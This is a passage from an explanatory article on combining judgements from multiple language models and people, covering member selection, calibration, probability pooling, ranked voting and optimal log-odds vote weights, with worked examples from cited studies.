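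In that run, the successful method chose GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, followed by Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from three other companies. All five were at least 72.9% accurate. Choosing by accuracy alone filled the first four seats with OpenAI models. To measure shared errors, the researchers assigned each model a hidden score on each question, and the model made an error whenever its score fell below a threshold. The correlation between these scores was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for those from different families.

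These correlations limit what any number of members can achieve. If every model has error rate $\epsilon$ and every pair of hidden scores has correlation $\rho$, the error of an infinitely large panel is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are each wrong 20% of the time, this gives about 16.6% at a correlation of 0.75 and 10.5% at 0.45. Mixing families of models can therefore be worth more than adding any number of models from the same one.

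The reduction from 16.9% to 16.3% was small, though, at six fewer errors per thousand questions for five times as many model calls. On MMLU, a panel of six had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 15.0% for the best model, GPT-4.1, in one run. On film reviews, where every model was between 91% and 96% accurate and the correlation averaged 0.90, selection made only a modest difference. Newer models are more accurate still, and accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so gains will probably be at the lower end of this range.

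Adding more members eventually made the panel worse. With all 13 models available for MMLU, the error rate rose to about 17.1%, higher than that of GPT-4.1 alone. The voting rule had too few questions to learn from. It learns the most likely correct answer for every possible pattern of votes, and 13 yes-or-no votes can form 8,192 patterns, so many patterns were rare or missing among the 8,000 questions. In theory, with the true probabilities known, extra votes should never hurt, because the rule can give them no weight.

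### Doctors and models diagnosing together

People may be better partners for a model than other models are, because they learned from different material and tend to make different mistakes. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform. Physicians had provided 40,762 diagnoses or ranked lists of diagnoses for these cases. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for each case. The mixed panels combined either one model or all five with one to five physicians.

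To combine the lists, the researchers gave each diagnosis a score of 1 divided by its rank, multiplied by the member's aggregation weight. Suppose a model has a weight of 1.5 and a physician has a weight of 1. The model's first choice scores 1.5 and its second scores 0.75. If the physician's first choice is the model's second, that diagnosis totals 1.75 and moves to the top. A single physician can change the result by supporting a diagnosis the model had already listed. If the model had not listed it, two such physicians would have to rank it first for it to come out on top.

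The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the panels on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Every member started with a weight of 1. After each training case, each member who was right gained weight equal to the share of the panel that was wrong. In a panel of three, a member gained two-thirds of a point for being the only one who was right, and nothing if everyone was right. The rule therefore rewards members for being right when others are wrong, which is how a weaker member can help the panel. Most physicians had judged too few cases to get a weight of their own, so they all shared one.

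Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. If experts are defined by measured accuracy, these models were the experts and the doctors were the lay members, despite their training. Seniority also did little to predict accuracy. Senior doctors, doctors in specialist training and junior doctors had similar distributions of accuracy, although medical students did worse.

Even so, adding one physician improved the accuracy of every model. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those missed cases, usually in first place, so a physician could supply the correct diagnosis that a model had missed in at least a tenth of all cases. Groups of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65% of the missed cases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were also less likely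 than two models to give the same wrong answer, so wrong diagnoses received fewer votes.

Combining models only with each other helped less than combining them with physicians. The panel of all five models clearly beat each of its members when the researchers counted any list that contained the correct diagnosis, but it was about level with the best model when they counted only the first diagnosis.

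A similar panel may gain less today. Current models are much better than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and presumably make fewer errors for doctors to correct. The platform also chose cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit for clinical practice. Still, measuring how often a physician is right when the model is wrong is a good test for any mixed panel, and it would be easy to repeat with newer models.

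The benefit may also depend on collecting the judgements separately. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases, some with access to a language model and some without. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it. Giving an expert access to a better judge does not ensure that the expert will give that judge's opinion the weight it deserves, whereas a voting formula at least applies the same weight every time.

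### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

In fact-checking, the usual hope is that many laypeople can replace a few experts. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared how 1,128 Americans recruited online and three professional fact-checkers rated 207 articles. Facebook's systems had selected the articles for checking, many because they seemed likely to be misleading. The professionals researched every article, while each layperson read only the headline and opening lines of 20 articles, spending an average of 36 seconds on each. The researchers then averaged the lay ratings in small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, giving each rating equal weight.

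Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd of laypeople can match professional fact-checkers. The three fact-checkers in their study gave ratings that correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When laypeople could see who had published an article, the average rating of eight of them correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly lower. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66, which is significantly higher than 0.62.

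But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.62 is the correlation between two individual fact-checkers, while 0.66 is the crowd's correlation with the average of three. An average is less noisy than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with each of the others at 0.62 would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. The researchers also had four experienced journalists check the same articles, and the journalists' average correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average. The 22 laypeople therefore matched the fact-checkers less closely than one more fact-checker would have, and much less closely than the four journalists did.

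That is still impressive for half a minute of reading per person, and ten lay ratings cost about 90 cents. For many purposes, an approximate rating for every article is more useful than an excellent one for a few. Crowds also did best on the clearest cases. A crowd of 26 classified articles as true or not true with 82.6% accuracy when all three fact-checkers had given the same label, and with 74.2% accuracy when the fact-checkers had disagreed. However, the experiment did not include a panel of experts and laypeople, so it does not show whether lay votes would improve a professional's verdict.

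It does offer some evidence on how to choose laypeople. Those who knew more about politics, or did better on a test of reflective thinking, agreed more with the fact-checkers. Limiting a crowd of 26 to the better half on either measure did not significantly improve the results, because averaging had already removed most of the individual noise. But this selection roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. Selection therefore helps most when the panel is small, as language-model panels nearly always are.

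Later work also favours crowds. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* cites several experiments in which fairly small groups of non-experts were nearly as accurate as experts. *Trust the crowd* reports that fact-checks by crowds reduce people's confidence in misinformation as much as experts' fact-checks do. That finding is useful for platforms such as X and Facebook, which now rely on notes from users, but a fact-check can persuade people without being correct.

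Results for human crowds are weak evidence about simulated ones, because the judgements of 22 people with different backgrounds and politics are much closer to conditionally independent than those of 22 copies of one model with different role prompts.

### Why people give each other too much equality

If people are on the panel, someone has to decide how much each opinion counts, and people are bad at deciding this for themselves. In experiments in Denmark, Iran and China, pairs of people made simple visual judgements and gave their own and their partner's opinions nearly equal weight, even when one of them was clearly better at the task. This *equality bias* persisted when the researchers told them how large the difference was, and when they could earn more money by being accurate as a pair.

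*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may weight opinions equally to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for difficult decisions. Members of small groups also tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which makes it harder to tell who is more competent. When the weaker member is wrong, equal weighting pulls the group towards the mistake.

Other experiments have measured how unequal two people can be before this outweighs the benefit of a second opinion. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes a study by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs looked for small differences in visual contrast. When two people disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar ability were more accurate than their better member, but very unequal pairs were not. According to *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*,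 a pair gained only if the weaker member's sensitivity was at least 40% of the stronger member's.

A simple model explains where this number comes from. Suppose each person reports how strong their impression is relative to its noise, which is roughly how confident they feel, and the pair adds the two reports. If their sensitivities are $s_1$ and $s_2$, with $s_1$ the larger, the pair's sensitivity is

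$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With equal weights, the pair's sensitivity is greater than $s_1$ only when $s_2/s_1$ is more than $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. If the pair instead weighted each report in proportion to that person's sensitivity, their combined sensitivity would be $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$, which is always greater than $s_1$. When errors are independent, even a very weak member therefore helps a little at the right weight, but can make the decision worse at equal weight.

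A designer who combines people's judgements should calculate the weights from each person's past accuracy rather than ask the group to agree on who deserves more influence. This is easiest if people submit their judgements privately, before they see anyone else's.

### How to pick the members

The following procedure works for models, role prompts and people, provided there are enough cases with known answers.

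1. Collect cases from the actual task and have every candidate judge all of them separately, in the format the panel will use. Treat a model with a role prompt and the same model without one as two candidates.

2. Give the first seat to the most accurate candidate. Differences of a few points may be luck: with 400 cases, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 2 points. If two candidates are this close, it is reasonable to choose the cheaper one.

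3. For every other candidate, count how many of the first member's errors it gets right and how many of the first member's correct answers it gets wrong. This needs more cases than one might think. A first member with 90% accuracy makes only 40 errors in 400 cases, and a percentage based on 40 cases can have a standard error of 8 points.

4. Try out panels using the intended voting rule, and keep a candidate only if it makes the panel more accurate. Under majority vote, add candidates in pairs, because a second member with an equal vote can only create ties. Try strong models from other companies before weaker ones, since they are more likely to combine high accuracy with different errors. In the tests by Turkmen and colleagues, the best panels had between four and six members.

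5. Compare the chosen panel with its first member on new cases. With many candidates, some combination will look good on the original cases by chance. If no panel beats the first member on the new ones, use that member alone.

6. Only then decide who counts as an expert, using the measured results. If there are enough cases, do this separately for each subject, since a model that is best on medical claims may be one of the weaker judges of legal ones.

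## Turning each member's judgement into a score that can be combined

After choosing the members of a panel, the designer must decide what each one should submit. The options differ in how much of a member's opinion reaches the final vote.

| Form | Example | What it needs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare vote | "Refuted" | Any model or person | How sure the member is, and its second choice |
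| Ranking | Refuted, then supported, then not enough information | A member that can order every option | The distance between the options |
| Stated confidence | "Refuted", 90% sure | A member that can judge its own reliability | How the other 10% is divided |
| Full distribution | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Access to the model's token probabilities | Often, the chance to reason first |

To write text, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, a program can read the logits for the tokens A, B, C and D just before the model answers, and apply softmax to those four alone. This is fast, but it prevents the model from working through the problem in writing first, and it can make a weak preference look strong. If the model gives 3% of its probability to A, 1% to B and the other 96% to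 tokens that are not answers, the program will report 75% for A.

Some closed models return only text, or probabilities for only a few tokens. The designer then has to ask the model to state its confidence in words, or ask it the same question several times and count how often each answer appears. When answers are free text, the designer also needs a way to decide which ones match. *CUSP* (2026) describes a system that groups answers by meaning and then averages the models' probabilities for each group.

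A true-or-false vote can lose information that a score keeps. In an experiment in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini judged which of two answers was correct, and 61.7% of its judgements were right. Four models then each reviewed these judgements. When they gave true-or-false reviews, 61.6% to 63.4% of the judgements they approved were right, depending on the reviewer. When they scored the judgements on a short marking scheme, with a pass mark of 4.5 out of 5, the range was 64.5% to 68.7%. Some of this improvement probably comes from the high pass mark, which rejects doubtful cases and has no equivalent in a true-or-false review.

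### Calibration and temperature scaling

A panel can combine its members' confidences sensibly only if 90% confidence means much the same from every member. A member has good *calibration* if it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, about 60% of the time when it states 60%, and so on.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) uses two common measures of how well a member's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. If a member averages 95% confidence on 100 cases and gets 80 right, and averages 65% on another 100 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points and the error is 0.10. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the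 confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A stated confidence of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

A member's confidence needs to be well calibrated and also higher when its answers are right than when they are wrong. A member that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the panel cannot use that confidence to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The Brier score reflects both properties, while expected calibration error measures only calibration.

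The simplest repair for an overconfident model is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same number $T$ before softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the logit for answer $k$. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. If only the probabilities are available, raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same result. At $T = 2$, for example, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.68, 0.16, 0.16). Temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers, so it has no effect on a bare vote.

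The designer chooses $T$ using cases with known answers, usually by finding the value that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall. Each member needs its own temperature. If a member is overconfident about law and underconfident about medicine, one temperature cannot correct both errors, but separate temperatures for the two subjects can.

Without this step, an overconfident member can decide a sum of probabilities despite having a small aggregation weight. Suppose the strong model in the tap-water example, with a weight of 4, gives "false" a probability of 0.60, and one weaker model, with a weight of 1, gives "true" 0.99. "True" then scores 4 × 0.40 + 0.99 = 2.59 and "false" scores 4 × 0.60 + 0.01 = 2.41, so the panel answers "true". Each model's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between its two probabilities, and the weaker model's gap is almost five times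 as large as the strong model's, which more than offsets its smaller weight.

If the weaker model is right only 82% of the time when it states 99%, a temperature of 3 corrects its figure to 0.82, and "false" wins by 2.58 to 2.42. Raising the strong model's weight to 5 would also reverse this verdict, but it would give the strong model too much influence whenever the weaker one's confidence was accurate. It is better to calibrate each member before choosing the weights.

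### Linear and logarithmic pools

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. If member $i$ gives answer $k$ the probability $p_i(k)$ and the weights $w_i$ sum to one, the panel's probability is

$$p_{\text{lin}}(k) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(k)$$

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the probabilities instead, with the weights as powers, and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$p_{\text{log}}(k) = \frac{\prod_i p_i(k)^{w_i}}{\sum_j \prod_i p_i(j)^{w_i}}$$

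Both formulas produce probabilities directly, so neither needs the second softmax that capped confidence in the rumour network. In the following example, an expert and a layperson each have a weight of one half.

| | Refuted | Supported | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Layperson | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Linear pool | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

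For the logarithmic pool, the products of the two members' probabilities are 0.18, 0.035 and 0.005. A weight of one half means taking square roots, which gives 0.424, 0.187 and 0.071. Dividing each by their sum, 0.682, gives the last row of the table.

The logarithmic pool leans further towards the expert because it combines ratios of probabilities. The expert considers "refuted" 18 times as likely as "supported", while the layperson favours "supported" by only 3.5 to 1. The pool also gives "not enough information" a probability of 0.104, slightly more than either member does, because rescaling raises all three figures. A linear pool always stays between the members' lowest and highest probabilities for each verdict.

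The logarithmic pool is very sensitive to probabilities near zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that any member with a positive weight can veto an answer by giving it a probability of zero, which is impossible in a linear pool. A tiny probability has nearly the same effect. If the layperson gave the three answers 0.001, 0.899 and 0.10, the linear pool would still put "refuted" at 0.45, but the logarithmic pool would put it below 0.10. A lay member could overrule a confident expert this way by mistake, for instance if a program rounds small probabilities down to zero. Setting a minimum probability, such as 0.01, prevents this.

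*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out that either pool can choose an answer that is no member's favourite. If one member gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, both pools choose the second answer. Unlike a vote, a pool can therefore occasionally be right when every member's first choice is wrong.

### When each pool is right

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions two members' reports must meet for each pooling rule to give the correct probability. Averaging is correct when the members describe alternative situations and only one of them applies. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being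 true.

Members of a panel more often offer separate evidence about the same situation, and averaging their probabilities then gives too cautious an answer. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before anyone examines it. One member studies a photograph, another reads a document, and each correctly concludes that the claim is 80% likely to be true. If their evidence is conditionally independent, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. Averaging gives only 80%, and so does the equal-weight logarithmic pool, because its weights sum to one.

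This is why averaged forecasts are often underconfident even when every forecaster is well calibrated. An uninformed member makes the problem worse. If an expert says 90% and a layperson who knows nothing about the subject says 50%, the average is 70% and the logarithmic pool gives 75%. Multiplying the odds gives 90%, because the layperson's odds are 1 to 1 and don't change the product.

For yes-or-no questions, multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, and all of these rules except averaging belong to one family:

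$$\text{combined log-odds} = a \,(\ell_1 + \ell_2)$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the members' log-odds. With $a = 1$, the rule treats the two reports as independent evidence. With $a = 0.5$, it is the equal-weight logarithmic pool, which is correct if both members are repeating the same evidence, or if their evidence is independent but each reports twice the log-odds that its evidence supports. According to Tammet and colleagues, earlier studies improved scores in forecasting tournaments by *extremizing*, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a number above 1 and corresponds to $a > 0.5$.

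Multiplying odds also requires a correction when true and false claims are not equally common. If only 30% of claims are true, each member's report already reflects that fact, and multiplying two reports counts it twice. The combined odds must therefore be divided once by the starting odds of 3 to 7, so two reports of 80% justify a probability of about 97%. Plain multiplication gives too low a probability in this case by Tammet and colleagues' own formula, although they write that it is too high.

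Elahi and colleagues estimated the best value of $a$ for 30 pairs of small open models, using two measures of confidence and two versions of their method. They calibrated each model, then found $a$ using questions with known answers. The best value was below 1 in 118 of the 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that median, two reports of 80% combine to about 86%, between the 80% of a simple average and the 94% for independent evidence. With one measure of confidence, the adjustment reduced the calibration error of one version from 0.100 to 0.055 without changing its final answers. The models in each pair had read each other's reasoning, which probably made their reports more alike, so 0.65 may be too low for members that judge separately.

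If the panel only needs a yes or no from two equally weighted members, averaging, the logarithmic pool and multiplying odds all give the same answer. Each gives "yes" exactly when the two members' probabilities add up to more than 1. The combined probabilities can still differ. If the members report 0.3 and 0.8, the three rules give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63 respectively. These differences matter if the panel has to pass doubtful cases to a person or act only above a certain probability.

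With three members, the rules can produce different answers. If the members report 0.95, 0.20 and 0.20, a linear pool averages them to 0.45, but a logarithmic pool gives 0.51 because it counts the confident member more heavily. Calibration therefore matters even more for a logarithmic pool than for a linear one.

The logarithmic pool also suits a panel that will receive more evidence later. *LLM-Prior* (2025) notes that, with this pool, the group reaches the same conclusion whether its members combine their opinions before or after seeing new data. A linear pool generally lacks this property.

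### Stated confidence in ReConcile

In *ReConcile*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) built an early panel that weighted votes by confidence, using ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. The models discussed each question for up to three rounds. The researchers could access the models only through their companies' services, so they prompted each one to give its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

The models nearly always stated high confidence, so Chen and colleagues converted their stated confidences into more widely spaced weights. They gave a weight of 1 to a confidence of 1, 0.8 to confidences from 0.9 up to 1, 0.5 to those from 0.8 up to 0.9, 0.3 to those between 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.1 to anything lower. They then added each member's weight to the score of the answer it chose.

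These weights let one very confident member outvote two hesitant ones. If two members back an answer with confidence 0.75 each and the third backs another with 0.95, the pair wins by 1.50 to 0.95 on raw confidence. Under the rule, 0.75 becomes 0.3 and 0.95 becomes 0.8, so the pair loses by 0.6 to 0.8. The weights are not calibrated probabilities, since a true probability of 0.3 on a yes-or-no question would be a reason to choose the other answer.

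On 100 yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, the weighted vote was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote and 74.7% for taking the most confident member's answer. The gain over majority vote is about two questions, too few to show that the weights helped. In another comparison in the same paper, majority vote scored 76% and weighting by raw confidence scored 78%, only a point below the new weights. Chen and colleagues also chose their weights after comparing several sets, apparently on the same questions, so 79.0% may be slightly too high. The poor result for the most confident member is more informative, since it suggests that stated confidence was a weak guide to who was right.

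### Combining softmax outputs directly

When a model's token probabilities are available, more recent work uses them instead of asking the model for its confidence. *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi, 2026) combines small specialist models, in areas such as code, mathematics, medicine and law, with a general one. Each model runs once per question, and the program reads its softmax distribution over the answer letters. The rest is arithmetic that takes less than a fifth of a millisecond.

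If the models all agree, the program combines their distributions directly in a weighted linear pool. If they disagree, it first flattens the distributions with a temperature above 1, because a distribution with nearly all its probability on one answer would otherwise hardly change in the next step. It then adjusts each distribution using weighted averages of the other models' distributions. The distributions of models with a good record in the subject change the least. Finally, the program sharpens the results and pools them, giving larger weights to models that have been accurate on similar questions.

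The table compares this method's accuracy with that of three simpler methods. The tests are MMLU, a harder version of it with ten options per question, a set of graduate-level science questions and a set of medical exam questions.

| Test | Best single model | One model chosen per question | Majority vote | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.61% | 77.31% | 73.51% | 79.80% |
| Harder MMLU | 53.90% | 52.30% | 51.02% | 55.36% |
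| Graduate science | 33.84% | 40.61% | 37.26% | 43.64% |
| Medical exams | 55.22% | 59.23% | 57.47% | 62.83% |

The full method beat the best single model on every test, by 1.5 to 9.8 points. On the science questions, most of the gain came from choosing one model per question by its past accuracy, before any pooling. This step raised accuracy by almost seven points, although no model scored above 34% overall. Mehrabi and colleagues do not name a separate set of questions for measuring past accuracy. If they measured it on the test questions, all the results that depend on it are too high.

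The comparison with majority vote also does not show that distributions are better than votes, because the majority vote weighted members equally and the full method did not. The paper does not report a plain average of the distributions, which would have separated the effect of using distributions from the effect of weighting. The elaborate adjustments seem to matter little, since the method scored 79.5% on MMLU with only one of its criteria, the gap between a model's top two answers. The tests also contain only multiple-choice questions.

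### What ranked ballots change

A ranking records a member's second choice without requiring the member to give a meaningful confidence score. This helps when similar answers split the vote. Suppose nine members classify a claim. Four choose "true", three choose "false" with "mostly false" second, and two choose "mostly false" with "false" second. "True" wins a plain vote, although five members think the claim is at least mostly false. Under *instant-runoff voting*, the answer with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes go to those members' next choices. Here "mostly false" drops out, so "false" wins by five to four.

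Rankings also limit the influence of an overconfident member. In a *Borda count* with three options, a member's first choice gets two points and its second gets one, no matter how sure the member is. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, warn that adding up members' own scores can let a single member decide the result. But a ranking does not distinguish a near-certain expert from one who can barely choose between two answers.

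Zhao and colleagues tested these rules on eight models and three tests with a voting program called GEDI. Ten copies of the same model ranked the options for each multiple-choice question, and the program applied five ranked rules and a plain vote to the same ballots. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test, no ranked rule differed from the plain vote by more than one point. The largest gain was 2.3 points, for a Borda count with a small Llama model, and some other differences favoured the plain vote. Panels of different models could benefit more from rankings because their second choices might vary more, but the study did not include any.

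The ranked rules were more useful for ruling out wrong answers. The Borda count and *ranked pairs*, a rule based on head-to-head comparisons between options, were better than a plain vote at keeping the correct answer among the top few. These rules would suit a panel that prepares a shortlist for a human expert.

Small models often failed to produce a usable ranking. The program needed ten complete ballots in the right format for each question, and the small Llama model produced them for only 1,946 of 5,700 MMLU questions, compared with 5,572 for GPT-4. Numerical scores were even harder for some models. GLM-4-9B, another small model, produced ten valid sets for only 332 questions. Zhao and colleagues generally counted only questions with valid ballots, so their results for scores and rankings often cover different questions. If a model's token probabilities are available, sorting the options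 by probability always gives a complete ranking.

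## Setting weights when each member's accuracy is known

A designer who knows how often each member of a panel is right can work out how much each vote should count, even if the members submit only votes. "Expert" and "layperson" here mean only higher and lower accuracy. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the best weights for yes-or-no questions in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm whose heads of production, marketing and personnel want the same outcome but differ in how well they can identify it.

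*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) presented the same result, which Lloyd Shapley had proved independently. Shapley later learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics, though they had not applied it to groups of people.

### Deriving the weight from Bayes' rule

Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and three laypeople are each right 70% of the time. They judge a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and their errors are independent. The expert says "false" and all three laypeople say "true".

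Bayes' rule starts with the odds before the vote, which are 1 to 1, and multiplies them by a factor for each vote. The factor is the chance of that vote if the claim is true, divided by its chance if the claim is false. A layperson says "true" to 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so each layperson's vote multiplies the odds by 7/3. The expert says "false" to 10% of true claims and 90% of false ones, which multiplies the odds by 1/9. The odds that the claim is true are then

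$$\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 1.41$$

This is a probability of about 58.5%, so the panel should side with the laypeople.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A member with accuracy $p_i$ then adds a fixed amount to the answer it votes for:

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

This is the *log-odds weight*, and the answer with the larger total wins. Turkmen and colleagues derive the weight in the same way for language models. The rule picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes, so no other way of combining the same votes can be right more often. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) point out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that the rule is also a standard machine learning method called naive Bayes.

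With natural logarithms, the expert's weight is 2.20 and each layperson's is 0.85. Any other base would multiply all the weights by the same number and leave the verdicts unchanged. Shapley and Grofman's paper prints base-10 logarithms and labels them as natural ones, but for this reason the error doesn't affect the verdicts. A member who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Weights grow fastest when accuracy is already high. Nine more points of accuracy add 2.40 to the weight of a member at 90%, compared with 0.39 for a member at 60%.

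If true and false claims are not equally common, the panel keeps its members' weights the same but adds the log-odds of the more common answer to that answer's total, as if one more member had voted for it. When 80% of claims are false, "false" starts with 1.39. An expert and one layperson who say "true" then lose to two laypeople who say "false", by 3.04 to 3.08.

This correction works only if each member is equally accurate on true and false claims. A member that always says "false" would be right on 80% of these claims, although its vote doesn't help tell true claims from false ones. When one answer is much more common than the other, designers should therefore measure each member's accuracy on true and false claims separately.

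### One expert and three laypeople

With equally common answers, the panel's vote can split in four ways.

| Laypeople who agree with the expert | Share of cases | Chance that the expert is right | Weight for and against the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.1% | 99.1% | 4.74 to 0 |
| 2 | 41.6% | 95.5% | 3.89 to 0.85 |
| 1 | 21.4% | 79.4% | 3.04 to 1.69 |
| 0 | 5.9% | 41.5% | 2.20 to 2.54 |

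Two laypeople cannot overrule the expert, even if the third abstains, because their combined weight is only 1.69. Only all three together can.

These weights give the same verdicts as letting the expert settle every tie, so the panel is right 91.0% of the time, as in the tap-water example. That is only one percentage point better than the expert alone, because the panel and the expert disagree only in the last row of the table, which covers 5.9% of cases.

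Equal votes, with a coin toss to settle ties, reach 84.7%. They do worse than perfect weights only because of two-two splits, where the expert's side is right 79.4% of the time but a coin toss picks it only half the time. In a panel like this, avoiding bad weights matters much more than finding perfect ones, because perfect weights gain one point over asking the expert alone, while equal weights lose more than five.

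The gain can be larger with two experts. Shapley and Grofman consider two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. One expert alone is right 90.0% of the time and a simple majority vote 87.7%, but a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The weighted vote follows the two experts when they agree and the majority of the other three members when the experts disagree.

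A member's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so it can keep the same weight in every panel it joins. Its influence on the verdict still depends on the other members, so the same layperson might settle many cases in one panel and none in another.

### More than two possible answers

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Rui Ai and colleagues use an extension of the formula to questions with $K$ possible answers, which they call the *Optimal Weight* rule:

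$$w_i = \log \frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

The extra factor appears because a member who is wrong has $K-1$ wrong answers to choose from. If each is equally likely, the chance of voting for any particular one is $(1-p_i)/(K-1)$. Dividing $p_i$ by this chance measures how strongly a vote supports an answer. With two answers, the formula reduces to the ordinary log-odds weight.

The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, no rule that uses the same votes and accuracies has a higher expected accuracy. The proof also gives the panel's confidence in each answer. If all answers were equally likely before the vote, applying softmax to their total weights gives the probability that each is correct.

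Agreement among laypeople is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers, because two laypeople would seldom choose the same wrong answer if they picked wrong answers at random. With four answers, the expert's weight rises to 3.30 and each layperson's to 1.95, so two laypeople who agree can now outvote an expert whom nobody else supports. If the expert chooses A, two laypeople choose B and the third chooses C, then B is about 1.8 times as likely to be correct as A.

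In this case, the panel's accuracy rises to 94.5%, and even with equal votes it reaches 92.1%, which is higher than the expert's alone. *Beyond Majority Voting* shows the same effect in a simulation with members who are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. As the number of possible answers increases from two to ten, the accuracy of the Optimal Weight rule rises from 91.4% to 96.8%, and that of majority vote from 85.1% to 95.5%.

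The formula requires that every answer is equally likely to be correct, that each member is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, and that wrong votes spread evenly over the wrong answers. To meet these conditions, the researchers randomly shuffle the answer labels for each question, then convert the verdict back to the original labels. Even if the correct answer was most often labelled C originally, it is equally likely to have any label after the shuffle.

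Shuffling is not enough if a model prefers a particular label. On one yes-or-no dataset in the same paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A 76% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it almost exactly half the time. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when A is correct and 50% when B is correct. Its overall accuracy is 70%, which would give every vote a weight of 0.85. But its vote for A should have a weight of only log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and its vote for B a weight of log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. A designer who finds such a bias can use these separate weights or ask the model each question in both orders.

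Shuffling also doesn't help when the same wrong answer tempts several members. It moves that answer to a random label, but everyone who falls for it still chooses the same label. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* calls such an answer a *lure*. Lures are a serious problem for the $K$-answer formula, which gives laypeople extra credit for agreeing on the assumption that they rarely agree by mistake.

In the tests of 71 models described earlier, two models that were both wrong on a four-option question chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. As a rough adjustment, we can change the number of wrong answers in the formula from three to 1/0.6, or about 1.7, the number of equally likely wrong answers that would produce this much agreement. The expert's weight is then 2.71 and the two laypeople's combined weight is 2.72. This is almost a tie, whereas the unadjusted weights seemed to give good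 reason to overrule the expert.

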